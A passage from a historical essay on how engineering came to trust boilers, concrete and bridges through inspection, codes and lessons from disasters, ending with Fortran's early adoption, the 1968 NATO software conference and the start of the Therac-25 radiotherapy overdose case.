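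The 1852 law seems to have worked. The economists estimated that it cut the explosion rate to about a third of what the trend alone would have produced. When they repeated the analysis as if the law dated from 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, which is some evidence that they were not just measuring a good decade. They projected that without the law there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years. So part of the improvement would probably have come without the law, but later.

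The economists give the water-pressure tests most of the credit for what the law achieved, and suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their figures can't really settle that, because they can't separate the effect of the research from other gradual improvements. People at the time had even less evidence. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained of a great number of accidents since the new law took effect, although by the economists' measure 1853 had fewer explosions for the distance travelled than any earlier year.

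### Insurers and the Brockton boiler

The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or the boilers in factories and mills, and Congress did not regulate locomotive boilers until 1911. Insurance companies took on some of the inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Because it had to pay when one exploded, it had a much better reason to inspect carefully than the inspector of 1838, whose income came from the five-dollar fees that owners paid him.

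Explosions were still common. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the ten years after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Hartford's data show 365 explosions in 1897. Typical pressures had risen from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. The number of boilers was also growing quickly, so we can't tell from the explosion counts whether individual boilers had become more dangerous.

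In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had about half the population. Leveson reports that high standards had been in force in Britain since the later nineteenth century.

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Hartford insured the boiler, and inspectors had examined it regularly since its manufacture in 1891, when it passed a water test at 150 psi. Hartford's inspector examined it on 28 December 1904, found no defects and declared it perfectly safe. The factory then ran on another boiler until 19 March, when workers relit the inspected one, and it exploded the next day.

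*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's own magazine, The Locomotive, attributed the explosion to a hidden crack. The boiler had lap joints, in which the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so each rise in pressure bends the plate slightly at the joint. Cracks start on the surface where the two plates touch, and they can run deep and far along the joint before they break through. Until then, nobody can see them and no water leaks out.

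Hartford had an obvious interest in blaming a crack that nobody could have found, but other evidence supports its account. The fusible plug had not melted, which is evidence against low water, the usual explanation. Five experts told the inquest that no known test could reveal such a crack. All five were boiler inspectors, two for the state and three for insurance companies, so they also had some interest in that conclusion. The district attorney decided that whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler was morally responsible.

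If he was right, more frequent inspections of the same kind would not have saved the factory. The inspector was competent and his employer stood to lose money if the boiler burst, yet he passed a boiler that was close to bursting. Boilermakers could avoid the problem with a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips. But butt joints cost more, and competitors could keep selling cheaper boilers with lap joints unless a rule prohibited them.

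### The boiler code

ASME's *Engineering History* states that no American state had a legal code for boilers before the Brockton explosion. Massachusetts did, however, require fusible plugs. After the explosion, the state appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published a full set of rules in 1908.

Manufacturers who sold boilers in several states had good reason to want one code rather than dozens. Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, argued for a uniform specification in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903). In 1911, as president of ASME, he proposed that the society write a national code. John Stevens, who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote it, and ASME also brought in manufacturers, users and government agencies. The code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, filled 114 small pages.

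Some engineers and companies derided the code as too complicated or too much like regulation. Boilermakers had also helped to write the rules for their own trade, and might have written them to suit established firms. But they had to publish the rules, so a customer or a rival could check any boiler against them. ASME could not force anyone to follow the code, but it became binding where a state adopted it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Duties of board of boiler rules* still requires the state's board to write rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization".

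For the cylindrical shell of a boiler, the code's central rule is one line of arithmetic:

allowed pressure = (tensile strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × factor of safety)

The reasoning treats the cylinder as two halves, divided lengthwise. For every inch of length, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Two strips of metal, one along each dividing line, hold the halves together. The boiler bursts when this force exceeds what the strips can bear. For a seamless shell, the bursting pressure is the tensile strength times the thickness, divided by the radius.

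Real boilers had riveted seams, and the rivet holes weakened the plate. A joint's efficiency is its strength as a fraction of the solid plate's strength. If holes three quarters of an inch wide are spaced two and a half inches apart, center to center, the metal between them keeps 70% of the plate's strength. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations show how an engineer also calculates the load that would shear the rivets and the load that would crush the plate in front of them, then uses the lowest of the three results.

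A boiler with a radius of 36 inches, half-inch steel plate with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi, and a joint efficiency of 0.70 would burst at about 535 psi (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.70 ÷ 36). With a factor of safety of 5, the owner may run it at up to about 107 psi. If nobody knows the strength of the steel in an old vessel, Pennsylvania Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure* specifies an assumed strength of 55,000 psi, provided the vessel doesn't run too hot.

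The factor of five allows for steel weaker than its maker thought, corroded plates, poor riveting, and a valve that opens late. But a 1913 manual, *Construction and Design of Boilers*, warns that steel can begin to stretch permanently at 40 to 45% of its tensile strength. A boiler working at a fifth of its bursting pressure may therefore already be at about half the pressure that would permanently damage it.

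The usual test raises the pressure in a boiler to one and a half times its working pressure. For the boiler in the example, that is about 160 psi, which loads the metal to 30% of its strength. The boiler fails if it leaks or stays stretched after the pressure is released. Inspectors use water because it hardly compresses, so a boiler that splits during the test does far less damage than one full of steam. The test catches mistakes the formula doesn't account for, such as bad plate or missing rivets. But it shows only that the boiler was strong enough on that day, and scale that builds up inside later can still let the metal overheat.

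The Brockton boiler had the same 36-inch radius, with plates three eighths of an inch thick. With the other values from the example, the formula would have allowed it about 80 psi. At that pressure the joint would fail only after losing four fifths of its strength, which a deep enough crack can cause. The factor of safety gives an inspector time to notice that a boiler is getting weaker, provided there are signs to detect. Nothing in a program corresponds to plate thickness, so programmers have never been able to gain time in this way.

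Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) notes that catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels were once far more common and are now extremely rare. ASME says its code contributed significantly to the decline. That is plausible, but it would be wrong to credit the code with the whole decline, because over the same decades welding replaced riveted seams, steelmakers produced more uniform plate, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines. Isolating the code's effect would require explosion rates and the trend before the code, as the economists had for steamboats.

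### Concrete as a trade secret

Concrete, like cast iron, is strong in compression and weak in tension. Builders reinforce it with steel bars where the structure will stretch, such as along the bottom of a beam. Once the concrete has set, nobody can see how many bars there are or where they lie.

In the 1890s clients could not easily judge the design either. Firms patented their own systems, and *Early Regulations on Reinforced Concrete* calls the material of that period a "proprietary mystery". The best-known system belonged to the French contractor François Hennebique. The engineer Mario Rinke explains in a chapter of *Changing Cultures* (Mascarenhas-Mateus, 2023) that Hennebique's Paris office did the calculations and drawings for licensed builders in other countries, and that clients usually did not receive them. A client had to trust the firm's reputation, much as Willison did with other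 teams' software.

The firm usually backed its work with a guarantee and a load test, in which workers piled weights on a finished floor and measured how far it sagged. A load test is good evidence that the tested floor can carry that load, but it doesn't show whether the floor above contains the same steel, or how much more weight the tested floor could take, since the builder stops before it breaks.

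Building officials were harder to satisfy than clients, and in Germany they often could not verify Hennebique's designs. His competitor Gustav Adolf Wayss invited Berlin officials to watch his tests, and Mathias Koenen, a civil engineer in the city's building administration, supervised them. Koenen worked out a first theory of how reinforced concrete slabs carry load, published it in 1886, and wrote a longer version for Wayss's advertising booklet in 1887. The theory was a real advance, but in 1888 Koenen became a partner in Wayss's firm and so began selling the product whose tests he had supervised.

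Wilhelm Ritter, a professor in Zürich, reviewed Hennebique's simplified calculations in 1899. He found that they often overestimated a structure's strength and had little connection with the established science of materials.

### Basel and the first rules

On 28 August 1901 the Hotel zum Bären in Basel collapsed during construction. Three experts, including Ritter, traced the collapse to a concrete beam on the ground floor that matched the plans but rested on an unsuitable support. They approved of the concrete mix and the arrangement of the bars. But the concrete had not reached the strength it needed, and the method of calculation had called for too little steel.

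The experts put most of the blame on haste. Workers had lowered the props and removed the moulds too early. Nobody had tested the materials on site, the architects had not checked the work, and the local contractor had not checked the details from Paris. The people who understood the calculations were in a different country from the workers who took out the props. The experts did not condemn Hennebique's system, but they said that reinforced concrete design lacked a thorough scientific basis.

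The Swiss Society of Engineers and Architects issued six pages of provisional rules in 1903. The rules set out the loads to assume, the stresses to allow in steel and concrete, the checks to make during construction, and how long to leave the props in place, but they did not prescribe a complete method of calculation. A final clause allowed exceptions supported by thorough experiments and competent experts.

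Another concrete building collapsed in Bern in August 1905. François Schüle, who had been one of the Basel experts and written the introduction to the rules, helped investigate. He concluded that the rules were sound and that the authorities, the architect and the engineer had not applied them properly. He may have been right, but like Yolland after the Tay disaster, he was judging something he had advised on. The federal government then appointed a commission, which produced an official code in 1909 after many laboratory tests. France had issued ministerial instructions in 1906.

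Prussia published its first rules in 1904 and new ones in 1907. These were stricter than the Swiss rules. A contractor had to prove the safety of each building with detailed calculations, using methods set by the rules, and could not start work until the building authority had approved the calculations. An official no longer had to know or trust the firm, because he could check the calculations himself.

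Wayss's former company dominated reinforced concrete in Berlin until the 1904 rules, according to Kuban (2019). The rules established a common method of calculation and made building permits more predictable, and several other firms entered the market. The rules therefore hardly favoured the dominant company, but others did gain from regulation. Rinke notes that the Swiss cement code of 1881, together with import taxes, helped to protect Swiss producers from larger German and French ones. Emil Mörsch, who had run the technical office of the German firm Wayss & Freytag, contributed to the German guidelines of 1904, and the firm paid for many of the tests behind his standard textbook.

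There is better evidence for the complaint that codes kept building practice from changing. In 1908 the Swiss engineer Robert Maillart wanted to build floors as flat slabs that rested directly on columns with flared tops, without beams. No theory could predict the stresses in such a slab, so Maillart built one in his company's yard, only 8 centimetres thick, loaded it at 144 points in turn and measured how it bent. He used the results to work out an approximate design method, and in 1909 he patented the beamless slab. The Swiss rules allowed engineers to rely on such tests, and flat slabs soon became common there. The Prussian rules of 1907 did not, and German engineers built almost none until theorists had modelled the slabs in 1920 and the code allowed them in 1925. The Germans had a reason for caution, since engineers can learn little about one slab from a test of a different one unless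 they understand why the tested slab held. But Maillart's floors stood, and German builders went without a cheaper method for about fifteen years.

The Prussian rules also worked much better for checking calculations than for checking buildings. For a Berlin grain warehouse of 1910 and 1911, Kuban found orderly calculations that seem to follow a company routine. They account for wind on the roof but not on the building as a whole, thirty years after the Tay Bridge fell. The structure nevertheless appears stiff enough. At the Berlin Aquarium, which was built in 1913 and is still open, a specialist contractor supplied one of the city's first true calculations for a rigid concrete frame. Investigators in 1953 found that the reinforcement did not match the plans, and Kuban's later survey found that the builders had left out about 40% of the main steel in the beams.

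## Collapses in methods engineers already trusted, 1907 to 1970s

By 1900 the designers of large steel bridges had much that Stephenson's generation had lacked. Steel mills tested their metal by standard methods, engineers could calculate the force in each part of a framework, and the leading firms had decades of experience. Large bridges still collapsed, and some of the worst failures of the twentieth century happened to respected designers who were extending a type of bridge with an excellent record.

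### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

The success of the Forth Bridge led engineers elsewhere to copy its cantilever design. In this design, an arm extends over the water from a pier on each side, an anchor arm behind each pier ties it to the shore, and a shorter span hangs between the outer tips. The Forth's main spans were 1,710 feet long. For a bridge over the St Lawrence at Quebec, the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania proposed a main span of 1,600 feet. The owners' consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper of New York, recommended 1,800 feet because the piers would then be cheaper and quicker to build.

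Cooper also changed the specification. According to Griggs, in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, he reduced the wind pressure from the original 56 pounds per square foot, which Britain had adopted after the Tay disaster, to 30. He allowed stresses in the steel of up to 24,000 pounds per square inch under the heaviest trains, when 16,000 was usual.

A government bridge engineer named Douglas objected to the high stresses. In July 1903 his chief, Collingwood Schreiber, proposed that the government hire another bridge engineer to examine every drawing. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) reprints Cooper's reply that this "puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept". Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, urged the owners to stop the plan. Cooper went to Ottawa, and Schreiber dropped the plan. After that, everyone treated the government's approval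 of drawings as a formality.

A very long bridge mostly carries its own weight. The designer has to estimate that weight before he can decide how thick to make the parts, then correct the estimate using the weight of the parts he has drawn. For ordinary bridges, experience made the first estimate so good that designers often skipped the correction. Phoenix's designer, Peter Szlapka, skipped it at Quebec. In April 1904 he expected the steel to weigh at most 62.7 million pounds. The steel in the finished drawings weighed 73.3 million pounds, 17% more. According to Griggs, the estimate was wrong because Szlapka kept the weights he had worked out for a 1,600-foot span after the span had been lengthened.

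Anyone who added up the weights from the drawings in early 1905 could have found the mistake before much of the steel was ready. Cooper learned of it from an inspector's report in February 1906, when a large part of the bridge already existed. He estimated that the mistake would raise the stresses by 7 to 10%, judged the increase safe and let the work continue. Where he had already allowed a stress of 24,000 pounds per square inch, an extra 7% would bring it to about 25,700, about 60% above the usual limit.

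The commissioners thought this error serious enough to have condemned the bridge had it been finished. But the bridge fell during construction, under far less than its full load, so the extra weight can't be the whole explanation. The failure began in the lower chords of the south anchor arm, the members along its bottom edge, which the load squeezed lengthwise. A slender piece of steel squeezed this way buckles, or bows sideways, under a much smaller load than would crush it. Each chord had four upright ribs, 54 inches deep but less than 4 inches thick. Light diagonal bars, called latticing, joined the ribs so that they would act together as one stout member.

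The latticing was too weak to do this. C. C. Schneider, a bridge engineer who reviewed the design for the government, found it out of proportion to the chords, and the commission's own tests led to the same conclusion. Designers had little to guide them. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that the commissioners found almost nothing useful in textbooks and journals. The Royal Commission (1908) compared Quebec with other great cantilevers and observed that builders often used one size of latticing for chords of very different sizes. Inspectors had tested the steel about 5,000 times. Phoenix had pulled some seventy full-size eyebars, the bars that work in tension, in its testing machine, but nobody had tested a latticed chord in compression.

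On 27 August 1907 Norman McLure, Cooper's representative on site, measured a rib that had bent 2¼ inches out of line, up from ¾ inch a little over a week earlier. Some workers were already worried enough to stay away, according to ENR, an engineering news magazine. The foreman announced he would stop work, then changed his mind overnight. Edward Hoare, the owners' chief engineer, agreed to continue, partly because he feared the men would leave for the season.

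Phoenix's resident engineer, A. H. Birks, insisted that the ribs had been bent before they went up. He had some basis for this, since workers had dropped that chord in the storage yard in 1905 and repaired it. He also knew how carefully the office had done its calculations, which put the stress well below the expected maximum. The commissioners wrote that for engineers "the force of such reasoning is very great". But the calculations depended on the ribs acting together, and McLure's measurements were evidence that they no longer did.

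McLure took the train to New York to consult Cooper, who telegraphed "Add no more load to bridge" to Phoenix's office on 29 August. The message arrived at 1:15 p.m. Deans read it at about three and waited for McLure, who was on his way. That evening, at almost the minute the bridge fell, they decided to leave the matter until morning. Of the 86 men at work on the bridge, 75 died, including Birks and the foreman.

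The commissioners blamed errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper, and denied that a desire to save money had caused them. Engineers Ireland quotes a less forgiving assessment, that the project nearly always put economy ahead of safety when the two conflicted. The commissioners also concluded that Cooper's record had justified everyone's complete confidence in him. If they were right, his excellent record did harm, because everyone else took it to mean that nobody needed to check him.

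The government then appointed a board of bridge experts, who rejected the old design. Griggs (2016), in *Quebec Bridge, part 2*, writes that everyone involved in the new bridge thought nothing could go wrong after so much checking. In 1916 a casting in the lifting equipment broke, and the central span fell into the river, killing 13 more men. The bridge opened the following year.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

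Wind destroyed several early suspension bridges. John Roebling studied those failures before designing his own bridges, which he protected with heavy decks, deep stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables. According to an article published by NASA (2013), other designers treated his Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 as a success to imitate, but over the next half century they left out the stays, then the trusses, and finally the heavy decks.

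When traffic crosses a suspension bridge, the cables change shape, and their tension helps to steady the deck. Deflection theory, a new method of calculation that the New York engineer Leon Moisseiff had done much to introduce, took this into account, so designers could justify much shallower girders. The theory covered traffic and the steady sideways push of the wind, but not wind that set the deck moving.

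Washington State's engineer Clark Eldridge had drawn a deck with a truss 25 feet deep for the Tacoma Narrows. Moisseiff replaced the truss with solid plate girders 8 feet deep, which cost less. The main span was 2,800 feet long, 350 times the depth of the girders and 72 times the width of the deck. Each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had opened nine years earlier.

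The deck moved up and down in the wind even while workers were building it. Other new suspension bridges had moved too, and engineers had added cables to control the movement. The engineers could not agree on where the cables should go (Petroski, American Scientist, 2004).

On the morning of 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell in waves 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock, it began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, tilting as far as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell. No people died, but a dog left in a car did.

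Physics textbooks long used the collapse as an example of resonance, in which a force pushes an object at the rhythm at which it naturally swings. A steady wind has no rhythm, but the eddies that form behind a bridge deck do. Structure magazine attributes the bridge's everyday bouncing to these eddies, but that kind of motion stops growing at a moderate size. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* argues that the eddies could not have produced resonance on the day of the collapse. The physicist Bernard Feldman, whose work AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* summarises, also found that the twisting did not peak at a particular wind speed, which it would have done in resonance.

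Most engineers now attribute the collapse to torsional flutter, in which a twisting deck produces the forces that twist it further. A small twist changes the airflow around the deck so that it pushes one edge up and the other down. If that push comes while the deck is already turning that way, the deck takes energy from the wind on every swing. When it gains more energy than friction in the structure removes, each swing is larger than the last. *Self-oscillation (2011)* compares this type of motion to a garden hose that whips around when water flows through it fast enough, even though the flow is steady.

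Engineers still disagree about why the deck suddenly went from bouncing to twisting. Federal investigators thought a slipping clamp on the north cable had probably started the twisting. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges (2015)* instead explains it by how the structure itself behaves in large movements.

The three investigators included Othmar Ammann, a leading bridge designer who had worked closely with Moisseiff. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of their 1941 report. They found that the bridge was well designed for all the steady forces engineers usually considered. They also thought the federal agencies that paid for it had been "entirely justified" in relying on the consultants' experience and reputation. The Quebec commissioners had thought much the same about Cooper.

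J. K. Finch, an engineering professor at Columbia University, was less generous. Four months after the collapse, he published a history of wind failures in suspension bridges. He wrote that the movements at Tacoma were not new but "had simply been forgotten". The last major failure had been at Niagara in 1889, before most of the designers of the 1930s had begun their careers.

F. B. Farquharson, a professor who had been studying the bridge's movements and filmed its last hours, continued his tests on models in a wind tunnel. In such tests, engineers raise the wind speed to find the point at which the motion begins to grow. The replacement bridge of 1950 had open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the deck to let air through. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, published by Washington State's transportation department, bridges built with US federal money must now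 undergo wind-tunnel tests during design. Engineers kept deflection theory for the loads it handled well and added the wind tests.

### Steel box girders, 1969 to 1971

Steel box girders, which are long, hollow beams of thin steel plates, spread quickly in the 1960s because they were light for their strength. Stephenson's Britannia tubes, whose models had crumpled at the top, were an early riveted form. Designers by then could calculate when a flat plate would buckle. Real plates buckled at lower loads because they were never quite flat and because welds shrank as they cooled, which left parts of the steel under stress before they carried any load.

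Four large box-girder bridges failed during construction within about two years. One over the Danube in Vienna buckled in November 1969. At Milford Haven in Wales, in June 1970, a plate inside the girder gave way above a pier as workers extended the span beyond it, and four men died. The West Gate Bridge in Melbourne collapsed that October, killing 35 (Firth, *Learning from history*). The British firm Freeman Fox had designed both the Milford Haven and West Gate bridges. A bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz fell in November 1971.

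At West Gate, workers were joining two halves of a span and found that one was about 4½ inches higher than the other. They loaded the higher half with concrete blocks to push it down, and a plate buckled. When they removed bolts to flatten the buckle, the span collapsed. Calculations for the finished bridge would not have covered those steps.

After Milford Haven, the British government appointed a committee under the physicist Alec Merrison. The committee's rules limited how uneven the plates could be and required designers to allow for welding stresses. They also required independent checks of the permanent structure, by an engineer from outside the design team, and of the contractor's method of putting it up. In later British practice, a separate firm checks the most complex bridges by making its own calculations instead of reading through the designer's.

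Schreiber had asked for much the same thing in 1903. A checker with his own figures would almost certainly have noticed that the Quebec Bridge weighed 17% more than Szlapka thought. He might not have noticed the weak latticing, since nobody had a good theory for it. At Tacoma an independent checker would probably have approved the design, because he would have used the same accepted theory as Moisseiff. The German engineer Joachim Scheer similarly found that more detailed calculation could have prevented hardly any recent failures, which usually resulted from possibilities nobody had thought to calculate (*Failed Bridges*, quoted in Happy Pontist, 2010).

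### A failure every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student in London, and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, proposed that these collapses had a common history. The first examples of a new type of bridge are cautious, and some effect, such as wind, is too small to matter. Designers then make the type longer and lighter, and each success makes them more confident. They forget why the early bridges were safe, and eventually the effect they have neglected becomes large enough to bring a bridge down. Sibly and Walker also noticed that their cases came at regular intervals:

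| Year | Bridge | Years since the last | What designers had neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee | | Sideways buckling of the girder |
| 1879 | Tay | 32 | Wind pressure |
| 1907 | Quebec | 28 | Weak latticing in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | 33 | Movement caused by wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | 30 | Uneven plates and welding stresses |

They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they offered the interval for discussion rather than as a serious finding.

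In 1993 Petroski extrapolated from this interval and predicted that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. Designers were rapidly lengthening these bridges, and the cables of several had begun to vibrate unexpectedly. Engineers fitted dampers, which work like shock absorbers, and no cable-stayed bridge suffered the collapse he had predicted.

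Petroski proposed two footbridges instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Both swayed so much when they opened, in 1999 and 2000, that the authorities closed them. People push slightly to the side with each step, and designers had ignored this because it had never mattered. Once the deck began to sway, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. A test with 150 people dancing on the Paris bridge had not revealed the problem.

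The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation well, but they are weak evidence for the timetable. Nobody died, and both bridges reopened after repairs. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that it "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new kind of behaviour. The prediction is very hard to get wrong if either a collapse or a temporary closure can fulfil it, in several types of bridge and over most of a decade. A cable-stayed bridge did collapse in Genoa in 2018, killing 43 people, but it was half a century old and its stays had corroded. Petroski expected the next test of the pattern around 2030.

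The original cases have problems too. Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents and built the pattern from five dates. With that many accidents, a researcher could probably find other sets at even intervals. They left out the Niagara suspension bridge of 1889, which would have broken the sequence. The Tay Bridge is also an awkward example of a type stretched too far, since Petroski himself notes that none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Most bridge failures have nothing to do with ambitious design. An American database discussed in Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* shows almost twice as many failures in 1993 as in any other year, because the Mississippi and Missouri flooded.

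Their explanation deserves more attention than their dates, but nobody in this debate has compared the number of ambitious bridges that stood with the number that fell. Without that comparison, we can't tell how dangerous it is to stretch a form. Designers have often done so without disaster. The George Washington Bridge had nearly twice the span of any earlier bridge and still stands. The collapses do show that a long record can mislead engineers about a new design, even when the change looks small. Engineers need to know what kept the earlier bridges safe before relying on such a record. Similarly, if a way of writing software has worked well on small programs, they need to know why before relying on it for larger ones.

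### Did engineers need the collapses?

Several important rules followed disasters. Britain's wind-pressure figure came after the Tay, the Massachusetts boiler rules after Brockton, and the Merrison checks after Milford Haven. After Tacoma, Ammann came close to saying that engineers learn only this way when he wrote that they must accept failures "as a price for human progress". In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, Petroski mentions a related argument, that a society whose structures never failed would be wasting materials on excessive caution.

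But in many of these cases someone had already proposed the remedy. Schreiber wanted an independent checker four years before the Quebec Bridge fell. Roebling had stiffened his decks against wind nearly a century before the Tacoma Narrows collapse, and Meier had called for uniform boiler rules two years before the Brockton explosion. The disasters gave people who already had good ideas the authority to impose them. That authority could also fade, as it did when Cooper nearly halved the wind figure adopted after the Tay Bridge collapse less than 25 years earlier, and no one stopped him.

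Other standards, including the Board of Trade's stress limit for wrought iron and the Swiss cement code of 1881, were introduced without a disaster prompting them. In 1901 British engineering societies set up a committee to standardise steel sections, mainly because making and stocking so many different sizes was expensive.

Materials testing improved reliability, and it owed less to disasters than any other kind of standard did. Foundry workers on the Tay Bridge had hidden holes in the iron with paste. Less than thirty years later, the commissioners investigating the Quebec Bridge collapse found the steel sound and the workmanship good. The Tay inquiry may have helped by exposing bad castings, but mills and their customers had their own reasons to test metal, since they had to agree on what the customer was buying.

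Insurance worked well for boilers because there were thousands of similar ones, and enough exploded for insurers to learn which were dangerous. Great bridges are too few and too different from one another for insurers to learn from in the same way. At Tacoma, the insurers formed a committee to investigate after the bridge fell. Professional societies could write and spread rules, as ASME did, but they could also spread mistakes. David Steinman, one of Moisseiff's leading rivals, said the whole profession shared responsibility for the Tacoma collapse.

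Theory let German engineers build flat concrete slabs with confidence, but at Tacoma an incomplete theory gave designers a reason to remove the weight and stiffness that had protected older bridges. Both the Quebec and Tacoma collapses were avoidable despite the gaps in engineers' knowledge. The Quebec commissioners believed that engineers in 1907 could have built a safe bridge of the same span by using considerably more metal. Ammann and his colleagues concluded in 1941 that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any feasible length, and that further research would make such bridges cheaper.

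## How programmers came to trust software before AI, 1950s to 1990s

In 1957 IBM sent its customers a compiler for a language called Fortran, and large numbers of programmers had to decide for the first time whether to trust code written by a machine. Until then nearly all of them had written in machine language, the numeric instructions a computer carries out, or in assembly language, which replaces the numbers with short names. A Fortran user wrote something close to algebra, and the compiler turned it into machine instructions.

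Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, explains in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the project began for economic reasons. Programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and finding mistakes took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time.

Most programmers thought a machine could not do their job well. Earlier systems for "automatic programming" had slowed computers by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters had also claimed that their systems could understand a user's needs almost as a person would, when the systems actually did clerical work, and did it clumsily. The doubts Backus describes were mainly about speed, and hardly at all about whether the code would be correct. His team feared that customers would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

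The compiler therefore had to find the short cuts a good programmer would use. Suppose a table has 20 rows and the computer stores it column by column. To find an entry, the computer can work out its position from scratch, which requires a multiplication. But if the program is moving along a row, it can add 20 to the previous position. One part of the compiler analysed the whole program to find where this would work. It wrote instructions for an imaginary computer with unlimited index registers, the small, fast stores that hold such positions, although the real computer had only three. Other parts of the compiler simulated the program to estimate how often each piece would run, then shared out the three registers to minimise wasted time.

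In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus recalls that his team sometimes thought the compiler's output was wrong, then studied it carefully and found that it was correct.

The compiler also made many real mistakes. In 1954 the team had predicted that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". After the release in April 1957, customers reported faults by telegram, letter and telephone until late summer, and IBM sent corrections to every installation. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, Ryckman remembers many translation errors at General Motors, where people read the output to "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity".

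His laboratory was nevertheless doing 40% of its computing in Fortran within eight months. Its studies found that Fortran cut programming effort by a factor of five to ten, and total cost, including computer time, by a factor of two and a half. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, put the cost saving at about four to one, and believed that Fortran was producing over half the instructions written for some sixty installations. When a manager who had been sceptical asked at the 1978 conference why people accepted Fortran so quickly, he replied that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

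So programmers adopted Fortran because it was cheap, while its compiler still had many faults. But they could find those faults by reading the compiler's output and comparing their programs' results with earlier calculations. Every customer ran the same compiler, and it treated the same program the same way each time, so one customer's complaint could lead to a correction for all of them. Over the years this gave compilers a very good record, and most programmers stopped reading their output. Compilers still have faults, although researchers have proved a few compilers correct.

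### The 1968 NATO conference

Compilers made programs cheaper to write, and people began to attempt much larger ones. IBM's operating system OS/360 took at least 5,000 person-years. In October 1968 more than fifty specialists met at Garmisch in Germany, at NATO's invitation, to discuss why such projects went badly. According to the conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that software needed the kind of theory and practical discipline that other engineers already had.

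Two participants were alarmed by the "seemingly unavoidable fallibility of large software", because a malfunction could kill people. Another, Graham, complained that programmers built systems the way the Wright brothers built aeroplanes, by building the whole thing, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. The comparison was inaccurate, since the Wrights had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

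Others at Garmisch were much less worried. Buxton said that 99% of computers worked tolerably well, and Kolence saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs, only in large systems. David said that estimates were often accurate to within 10 to 30% when a task resembled earlier ones, but that nobody could calculate the risks of a task with new ideas in it. Bridge designers faced a similar problem when they extended a familiar type of bridge beyond their experience.

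The historian Hellige (2006) calls the usual account of a "software crisis" greatly exaggerated, and notes that the conference organisers offered remedies along with it. Naur and Randell warned that the conference had concentrated on problems and understated the field's achievements. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell wrote that packaged software, which hardly existed in 1968, had been very successful, but that some large systems built for a single customer still had much the same problems as in 1968.

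### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

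The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread out a fairly weak beam. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. Its third position held a mirror and a lamp, which staff used to line up the patient while the beam was off. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at nearly full strength.

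On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing routines from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

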